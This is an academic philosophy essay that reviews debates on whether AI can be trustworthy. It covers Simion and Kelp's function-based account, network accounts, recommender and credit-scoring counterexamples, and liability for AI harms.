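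Ryan has the better account of betrayal. By Simion and Kelp's own theory, an alarm clock should ring at the hour its owner sets, so the owner has a normative expectation of it. But if the clock fails to ring, it has not betrayed the owner. Simion and Kelp could use a weak sense of "betrayal" that covers alarm clocks, but philosophers brought betrayal into the discussion to distinguish trusting a friend from relying on an alarm clock.

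It might be better for Simion and Kelp to drop betrayal altogether. As they note in a footnote, believers can trust a God whose perfect nature rules out any risk of betrayal. If trust doesn't require that risk, they can agree with Ryan that AI never betrays anyone and still maintain that it can be trustworthy.

Simion and Kelp could still distinguish trustworthiness from mere regularity. A computer that runs hot may reliably warm its owner's feet, but it isn't trustworthy to do so, because that isn't what it is for. Ryan could accept this distinction under another name. Following Fabio Fossa, he describes disappointment as the proper reaction when something fails to meet "functional expectations", and treats this as a matter of reliability. So both sides can say that a diagnostic AI should find tumours and that some systems do this better than others, though Simion and Kelp call the good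 ones trustworthy and Ryan calls them reliable.

### Trusting cars and diagnostic software

Kelp and Simion think that ordinary language supports their use of "trustworthy". We say that we trust our own car because it is nearly new and well maintained, and that we don't trust the neighbour's because it hasn't passed a safety test in years. If it is impossible to trust a car, these statements are mistaken, and the sceptic has to explain why so many people make them. Viehoff (2023) gives similar examples of people trusting Google Maps to find the fastest route, not trusting a vacuum robot to clean the flat properly, and wondering whether to trust a phone battery during a run.

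This shows that people use the word "trust" for artefacts, but they also use it for things without functions. Someone about to cross a frozen lake may say that they don't trust the ice. Natural ice doesn't have the function of carrying walkers, so on Simion and Kelp's account it has no obligation to hold and is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. They too must therefore accept that people sometimes use "trust" loosely to mean "rely on", and Ryan can say the same about talk of trusting cars.

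Kelp and Simion also object to the sceptic because they worry that people won't use what they don't trust. They say that AI is now much better than human doctors at diagnosing certain cancers, but that patients may not use it if told they can rely on it without trusting it. So Kelp and Simion want an account on which trusting it can be rational.

AI has real benefits in breast cancer screening. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report a randomised Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% with standard double reading, and raised no more false alarms. The trial did not test AI alone, but the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found about as many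 cancers as two radiologists did.

But we can't infer what trustworthiness is from the usefulness of trust in AI. If patients refuse a good system, evidence of its accuracy or a doctor they already trust may persuade them. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, which draws on Singapore's experience, similarly recommends speaking of the reliability of AI tools and of trust in the developers and professionals who deploy them.

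A thinner notion of trust could also serve the same purpose. *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, a paper on AI in clinical practice, describes Ferrario and colleagues' view that trusting a medical algorithm means relying on it while relaxing one's monitoring and control of what makes it reliable. This distinguishes a radiologist who rechecks every scan from one who lets the system work unsupervised, a difference that matters in a hospital. It doesn't require the algorithm to have obligations or a good will.

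### Trusting the network

Song tries to keep the goodwill account while allowing for trustworthy AI today. An AI is part of a network that also includes its designers, the companies that sell it, and legal and social institutions. Song proposes that we can and should trust the whole network if the technology is reliable and the people involved are trustworthy. The talk abstract *A Network Account of Trustworthy AI* (Song 2024) adds that the designers and companies must consistently fulfil their commitments out of goodwill, and that well-established social systems must govern the use of AI.

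Ryan had already considered a similar proposal by Jeff Buechner and Tavani, who argue that we can trust mixed groups of people and artificial agents. Their example is an auction on eBay. Ryan thinks that users trust the company and its staff to deal with fraud, but only rely on the website and its algorithms. Song could accept all of this. She differs from Ryan mainly in calling the combination "trustworthy AI", even though most of the trustworthiness belongs to the people.

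One of Kelp and Simion's two objections is that if we can trust networks, then networks can betray us, which they find no more or less plausible than betrayal by an AI. This comparison seems wrong, because networks contain people. If a company hides a known fault in its diagnostic system, the patients it harms have good reason to feel betrayed, even if they don't know which manager made the decision.

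Their other objection is better. A network can be systematically unjust even if all its members have goodwill and all its machines are reliable, and Song's account implies that we should trust it anyway. Imagine an accurate screening system, run by kind and competent staff, in a clinic that opens only on weekday mornings. People who can't leave work never get screened, though nobody wishes them harm. Song could reply that good institutions would notice the problem and correct it. But then the condition on institutions has to include justice as well as goodwill and reliability.

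Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026) develop Song's account further in *Beyond the algorithm*, which divides the network into four parts: the technology, its developers, the professionals who use it, and the social and legal systems around it. Each part needs different qualities. For example, the technology should be reliable, developers should show goodwill and transparency, and doctors should know when to question a surprising diagnosis. The qualities now explicitly include fairness, which partly meets Kelp and Simion's objection, although the network could still be unfair even if each part is fair.

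The harder problem is to combine these qualities into one verdict. Song and colleagues reject a simple weighted sum, because it is unclear how to put accuracy and goodwill on one scale or how much weight to give each. They also reject a strict ranking, under which a tiny gain in the most important quality would outweigh huge losses in all the others. Their alternative combines a ranking with minimum standards. Each quality *j* gets a score *a*(*j*) between 0 and 1, and the context sets a threshold *t*(*j*) for it. If any high-priority quality falls below its threshold, the network is untrustworthy. If they all pass, its trustworthiness is

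*V* = the sum over all *j* of *u*(*j*)(*a*(*j*)),

where *u*(*j*) is a function that converts the score for that quality into a value. For reliability, they suggest squaring the score, so that a fall from 0.95 to 0.90 costs about 0.09 instead of 0.05.

They apply this to two imaginary networks for detecting breast cancer. In one, the AI is 95% accurate, but the developers are secretive, the doctors lack training and no legal framework assigns liability. In the other, the AI is less than 70% accurate and the doctors again lack training, but the developers are open about its faults and the law protects patients. Song and colleagues judge both networks untrustworthy and the second one worse, because it fails on reliability, which they rank highest.

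The thresholds are sensible, since no amount of openness makes up for a test that misses most tumours. The rest of the method is less convincing. Song and colleagues object that accuracy and goodwill don't fit on one scale, but then put them on one by converting them into values and adding them up. They also concede that many people may prefer the second network, and say that other settings of the formula would rank it higher. The method can therefore support either ranking, and people still have to decide what matters most before they use it.

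Song and colleagues also criticise Simion and Kelp's account directly, arguing that having an obligation seems to presuppose some agency, which current AI lacks. They cite Carter as sharing this concern, but Carter raises the objection only to dismiss it as uncharitable. Without Carter's support, Song and colleagues have little argument for this point, since the obligations Simion and Kelp have in mind come from functions and needn't be moral.

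Song and colleagues also object that accounts like Simion and Kelp's reflect Western ideas of trust. In Confucian thought, *xin*, roughly trustworthiness, is one of the five constant virtues and involves more than keeping one's word. A person with *xin* who promised to help a friend, then learned that the friend had committed murder, would recognise that the promise no longer binds. An AI would need ethical judgement and sincerity to be trustworthy in this sense. This is a good reason not to assume that everyone means the same thing by "trustworthy". But Song and colleagues say that their own network account can work with either a demanding notion of trust or a thin one based on obligations, so they can't treat the Confucian notion as the only correct one.

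### Who is responsible when an AI fails?

Simion and Kelp don't answer Ryan's worry about diverted responsibility in either paper. They come closest at the end of their reply, where they say that moral norms govern whether and how people should use AI systems, and whether they should modify them. This leaves room to hold people responsible, but it doesn't address Ryan's fear that calling AI "trustworthy" will make it easier for them to escape blame.

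Kelp and Simion could reply that a standard for machines helps us hold people to account. Finding that a car's brakes were defective, for example, is often the first step towards making the manufacturer pay, rather than a way of excusing it. Song and colleagues note that under strict product liability, which many legal systems recognise, the victim of a crash caused by defectively designed software could sue without proving that the company was careless. A judgement that an AI has failed to meet its functional obligations could play a similar role. But for this purpose, Kelp and Simion would be better off dropping the idea that an AI can betray us, because people tend to blame whoever betrayed them.

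Song and colleagues answer the worry more directly by proposing that companies, developers, manufacturers and professionals share strict liability when the use of AI causes harm. Their model is market-share liability, under which all the makers of a defective product pay in proportion to their market share if nobody can tell whose item caused the injury. The comparison is imperfect, since a hospital usually knows whose software it uses but may not know whether the software or the doctor was at fault. But such a rule would keep responsibility with people, whether or not anyone calls the AI trustworthy.

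## Can an AI fulfil its functions and still be untrustworthy?

A diagnostic AI that misses simple tumours is bad at its job, so Simion and Kelp can easily explain why it isn't trustworthy. A harder case is a system that does its job very well when the job itself is bad for the people it affects. In two of the four commentaries, Carter and Rune Nyrup each argue that Simion and Kelp have to call some such systems trustworthy.

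### Carter's dilemma

Carter distinguishes between representational and practical functions. A cancer-diagnosis AI has a representational function because it is meant to get something right about the world. Its developers train it to recognise tumours without mistaking healthy tissue for them, and it is valuable to them only as far as it succeeds. FaceNet, which identifies faces in images, also has a representational function. Other systems have practical functions. AlphaCode, from Google's DeepMind, writes programs that solve coding problems, and YouTube's recommender system keeps people watching, which brings in advertising revenue. Some systems combine the two, such as a DeepMind agent that has to recognise people's behaviour in a simulated world and also move objects around in it.

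According to Carter, YouTube's recommender prioritizes videos that will keep someone watching over videos that better match what they have watched before. He cites research he did with Alfano and others that links this practice to the disproportionate amount of conspiratorial content the system recommends.

The dilemma is about which functions matter for trustworthiness. If they all do, YouTube's recommender is maximally trustworthy if it keeps people watching as well as possible, whatever it shows them. Carter thinks this can't be right, because the recommender is a paradigm of untrustworthy AI. If only representational functions matter, the recommender no longer counts as trustworthy, but neither does AlphaCode or most other AI. Carter doesn't see how we could then use the account to distinguish AlphaCode from the recommender. He calls his worries "quibbles" and thinks the account is promising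 overall.

Kelp and Simion agree that it would be implausible to count only representational functions. Doing so wouldn't solve the problem anyway. Suppose a police state uses an accurate face-recognition system to find dissidents. The system has a representational function and fulfils it, but the dissidents have no reason to trust it. The important difference between AlphaCode and the recommender is probably whether the system's function matches what its users want, rather than how accurate it is. Programmers who use AlphaCode want working code, which is what it is for, whereas few viewers want to watch videos for as long as possible.

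Carter also lists ChatGPT among the systems without a representational function. He wrote in early 2023, when ChatGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, and said that its developers had optimised it for conversational fluency, even at the expense of accuracy. But OpenAI now says that it designs ChatGPT to help people make progress, learn and solve problems, and that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks (*What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, 2025). Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, includes the principle "Seek the truth together". According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI has also committed to optimising its models' responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue.

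If these statements are sincere, ChatGPT's design function now seems to include some concern for the truth. Its etiological function depends on what has kept it in existence. OpenAI also pays attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But people might also come back to a chatbot because it flatters them. If flattery explained why a chatbot continued to exist, then under Simion and Kelp's rule that etiological norms override design norms, flattering users would take priority over its developers' better intentions.

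### Recommenders and credit scorers

Nyrup's first counterexample is also about recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media and products in online shops. Their designers want them to increase engagement or sales. They do this well, which helps explain the success of TikTok, YouTube and Amazon and therefore why such systems continue to exist. So increasing engagement and sales is both their design function and their etiological function. But they can do it by making people addicted, by exploiting anger and fear, or by gradually leading users towards more extreme content.

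Nyrup's second counterexample is a credit-scoring system that is accurate overall but less accurate for minorities. He points out that this kind of bias can arise even when the data are accurate and represent everyone, though people often blame it on bad data. The best way to increase overall accuracy is sometimes to fit the majority closely and treat a small group as noise. Under some conditions, it is mathematically impossible to make a system more accurate for the minority without making it less accurate overall.

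An invented example shows why a lender might choose the biased system. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, and 50 of them belong to a minority.

| System | Correct for the majority | Correct for the minority | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% (874 of 950) | 60% (30 of 50) | 90.4% |
| B | 90% (855 of 950) | 80% (40 of 50) | 89.5% |

A lender that only wants to make the fewest mistakes will choose A, although A misjudges twice as many minority applicants as B. If systems like A continue to exist because lenders value their overall accuracy, A fulfils its function better than B. Predicting who will repay is a representational function, so the example is a problem for the account even if only representational functions matter to trustworthiness.

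Nyrup thinks Simion and Kelp go wrong because they start from simple tools. Knives continue to exist because they help their users, who are usually also the people who need to trust them. But companies also use AI to find vulnerable people and show them advertisements for gambling or worthless degrees. If an artefact works against the people who are supposed to trust it, its working well gives them no reason to trust it.

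One might try to fix this by specifying who has to benefit. On Simion and Kelp's theory, a thing gets an etiological function only if what earlier things of its type did was beneficial, but they don't specify to whom. If users had to benefit, keeping people watching would be a function of a recommender only insofar as it was good for the viewers. That would help with YouTube but not with credit scoring, because the user there is the lender. Simion and Kelp would have to count the applicants' interests too, and decide how to weigh them against the lender's. This would bring moral judgements into a theory that is supposed to derive obligations from functions alone.

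### Could fairness be one of the functions?

Simion and Kelp could instead say that avoiding bias and polarisation is among these systems' functions. Nyrup considers two versions of this answer.

In the first version, fairness is a design function because many designers want their systems to be fair. This doesn't cover systems whose designers don't care about fairness. It also has an odd consequence, which Nyrup illustrates with two recommenders. The designers of S1 want it to avoid polarising people, but it reduces polarisation only slightly. The designers of S2 want only engagement, which it achieves. S1 fails at one of its design functions while S2 fulfils all of its own, so S2 seems more trustworthy, even though any success at reducing polarisation should count in S1's favour.

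Kelp and Simion could answer by drawing on their reply to the commentaries, where they say that YouTube's recommender is not trustworthy when it comes to preventing conspiracy theorising, since it has no function of doing so. By the same reasoning, S2 isn't trustworthy at all when it comes to avoiding polarisation, and S1 is at least a little better. Which recommender is more trustworthy would then depend on whether the context makes polarisation relevant. If it does, S1 can be the more trustworthy one. But S2 would then rank lower for failing to do something it had no obligation to do. The explanation would therefore rest on what people want from a recommender rather than on the recommender's obligations.

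In the second version, fairness is an etiological function because people are more willing to use fair systems, which helps explain why those systems continue to exist. Nyrup replies that this may not be true, since bias and polarisation have only recently become widely recognised concerns. He also thinks the explanation is circular. We need a theory of trustworthiness to work out which systems deserve trust, so it shouldn't define trustworthiness by the features that make people trust a system. A type of AI could also survive because people believe it is fair when it isn't.

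The charge of circularity is not entirely convincing. A hospital might keep using a fair system because its patients do better, whether or not anyone trusts it. Fairness would then help explain the system's survival without any appeal to trust. The other two objections are stronger. Whether fairness has helped a type of AI survive depends on its history, and fairness could easily have played no part in the survival of credit-scoring systems that make lenders money.

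### Obligations from social practices

Nyrup keeps the idea that being trustworthy means being disposed to fulfil one's obligations, but he proposes a different source for an AI's obligations. Unlike knives, AI systems often do things that people would otherwise do, such as diagnosing patients. He therefore proposes "modest anthropocentrism". On this view, an AI's obligations come from the norms that should govern its role in a social practice, taking into account how the AI may change that practice. This makes AI systems somewhat like human participants, but it doesn't require them to be conscious or morally responsible.

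Following Sally Haslanger, Nyrup understands social practices as patterns of learned behaviour that let people coordinate and hold each other accountable through shared meanings. For example, telling someone that their biopsy came back positive counts as a diagnosis only if the right kind of person says it in the right kind of setting. The speaker then needs adequate evidence, and the patient becomes entitled to certain kinds of help. An AI participates in a practice if it does something that plays the same role as one of these meaningful actions, or if it contributes to what the human participants do. So both a fully automatic diagnostic system and one that only advises a doctor participate in medical diagnosis.

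An AI isn't simply subject to the same norms as the person it replaces, because other people can make up for what it lacks. As a first approximation, Nyrup proposes that the right norms are those that would best allow the practice to achieve its overall social function. Medical diagnosis, for example, helps distribute healthcare and excuse sick people from some of their usual duties. It also supports patients' autonomy, since they need to understand their condition to give informed consent and plan their lives.

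If a diagnostic AI can't explain its results, this may not matter as long as doctors still understand the patient's situation well enough to explain it themselves. But if doctors leave so much of the thinking to the AI that they lose this understanding, patients no longer get the explanations they need, and Nyrup says the AI then has an obligation to provide them.

Nyrup's version is better than Simion and Kelp's treatment of explanations because it covers what the doctors know, as well as how much of the diagnosis patients could understand. But it means that an AI can become less trustworthy when its users become lazier, even if the AI stays the same. It may be more natural to say that the hospital has an obligation to keep its doctors competent or buy a different system.

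Kelp and Simion doubt that Nyrup's proposal solves the problem it is meant to solve. They say that the social function of YouTube's recommender is to recommend watchable content, and that it could do this perfectly while promoting conspiracy theories. But this moves rather quickly to the recommender's function, since on Nyrup's view we first need to know which practice the recommender participates in. If the practice is entertainment, Kelp and Simion may be right. If the practice is learning about the world, a recommender that spreads conspiracy theories undermines it, however watchable they are. Someone still has to choose between these descriptions, just as, on Simion and Kelp's account, someone has to choose which type an AI belongs to.

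Nyrup admits that practices can have unjust ends, and that it would be unsatisfactory to call an AI trustworthy for serving such ends. He suggests that we might define social practices as patterns of behaviour that benefit everyone or let people hold each other appropriately accountable. Kelp and Simion answer that YouTube's recommender might then not be taking part in a social practice. This is a good objection, because if there is no practice, there are no norms for the recommender's role, and the account can't explain what the recommender is doing wrong.

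Simion and Kelp also consider whether an AI could come under moral norms by participating in a practice. This seems to cover too many things, since other artefacts and even natural kinds participate in practices. Restricting it to things with human-like roles doesn't help much, they say, because factory machines have taken over human jobs and we don't think that moral norms apply to them. But even if it would be strange to blame a welding robot for being immoral, we can still say that the value of human life is why it should stop when someone steps in front of it. Simion and Kelp already accept that artefacts can have obligations without being moral agents, so they need a further reason why a robot's obligations can't come from moral considerations about its role.

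### The trustworthy gang member

Kelp and Simion mainly respond to the counterexamples by accepting what their account implies about YouTube's recommender and arguing that it isn't a problem. If the recommender has a maximally strong disposition to keep people watching, it is maximally trustworthy for that task, but it isn't trustworthy for preventing conspiracy theorising or doing the morally right thing.

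But one might still worry that the recommender is a trustworthy AI overall, because it fulfils all its obligations. Kelp and Simion answer that "trustworthy AI" is an attributive phrase, like "trustworthy babysitter", and that someone can be a trustworthy gang member. If the boss orders a killing, a gang member who can be counted on to carry it out swiftly is more trustworthy as a gang member, though killing is much worse than promoting conspiracy theories.

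The example is plausible, and other work on trust supports it. *Demoralising Trust* points out that a theory on which people can only trust each other to act morally must deny that corrupt politicians ever trust each other to do corrupt things. It also argues that trust often has little to do with the other person's moral qualities, for example when we trust colleagues to do a good job. So trustworthiness in general doesn't seem to require good ends.

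But the person who trusts the gang member is the boss, who wants the killing. The victim has no reason to trust the gang member. Likewise, YouTube's recommender may be trustworthy for the company that earns money from it. The policy debate is about whether the public should trust AI, and most people are in the position of the viewer or the loan applicant.

Treating "AI" like "babysitter" or "gang member" also raises a problem. We can infer from those nouns what the person is supposed to do, but being an AI is not a job. "Trustworthy recommender" works as Kelp and Simion suggest, but we learn very little from "trustworthy AI" about which actions matter, so the speakers' interests mostly have to determine which ones do. When the speakers are members of the public, those interests will often include not being harmed or treated unfairly.

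Nyrup suspects that policymakers use "trustworthy" in a moral sense. They want people to trust AI when, and only when, this would be morally good, not in the way that a murderer might trust a good sword. Nyrup doubts that any theory can capture this sense without substantive moral commitments. The gang member example shows that "trustworthy" also has a sense without such commitments, but we can't infer from it which sense policymakers need.

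### Safety and justice on the policy lists

Simion and Kelp's reply is a problem for them because they also want to explain the official lists. On their account, fairness belongs on the list for a type of AI only if that type's functions require it. But if a credit-scoring system survives because it makes money for lenders, and its designers have no interest in fairness, fairness isn't on the list for that system. The account therefore doesn't explain why policymakers demand fairness from such systems, which are the kind that prompted the demand.

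Kelp and Simion hold that moral norms apply to our use of AI, so we have reason to use YouTube's recommender cautiously, change it or perhaps not use it at all, because it promotes conspiracy theories. They insist, however, that these norms don't affect how trustworthy it is. This is consistent, and it lets them condemn everything that Nyrup condemns. But it means that ordinary morality, rather than the theory of functions, explains why we should demand justice from many AI systems, even though they had presented the theory as the missing explanation of the lists.

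Simion and Kelp could appeal to the law. If a government bans biased credit-scoring systems, and later systems survive partly because they are fair, fairness may become part of their etiological function. A policy list could then help create the obligations it contains. But this wouldn't explain why the government was right to put fairness on the list.

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, ask what the notion of trustworthy AI is for. They examine the European expert group's ethics guidelines, which contain the same seven demands as the later ALTAI checklist. Only one of the seven, technical robustness and safety, covers accuracy and resistance to attacks. Zanotti and colleagues conclude that the notion is useful because it adds ethical demands to reliability. They allow trust in AI to differ from trust in people, so an AI can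 be trustworthy without goodwill or moral obligations, but it must be reasonably fair and transparent.

The guidelines also base the seven demands on four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. This somewhat weakens Simion and Kelp's complaint that such lists lack an underlying rationale. The principles are themselves a list, and nobody has shown that a single property unites them, but they explain why a biased system is a problem even if the bias is good for business.

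One of Zanotti and colleagues' examples is easier for Simion and Kelp to answer. Some AI systems recognise skin cancer about as well as doctors do in tests but perform significantly worse on dark skin. Simion and Kelp can say that such a system fails to fulfil its function for patients with dark skin, because recognising their cancers is part of what it is for. This answer depends on describing the function as finding skin cancer in everyone. If the function is instead to be right as often as possible across all patients, the case is like that of the credit-scoring system.

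Trustworthiness may be able to depend on morality without machines having moral duties. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe Philip Nickel's view that an AI can be the object of a moral obligation without being its bearer. When a doctor lets an AI answer some medical questions, the people who made it are obliged to ensure that it works as it should, with due regard for values such as fairness. We could then call an AI trustworthy if it does what its makers ought to ensure that it does. YouTube's recommender would fail this test if the company ought to stop it from promoting conspiracy theories, and we could say so without calling the software itself immoral.

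Durán and Pozzi object that this may be trust in the makers rather than in the AI. The objection is less serious for a theory of trustworthiness, since we can assess a bridge by what its engineers owed the public and still be assessing the bridge. But Simion and Kelp couldn't adopt the proposal without a major change to their account, because the obligations that matter would no longer belong to the AI or come from its functions.
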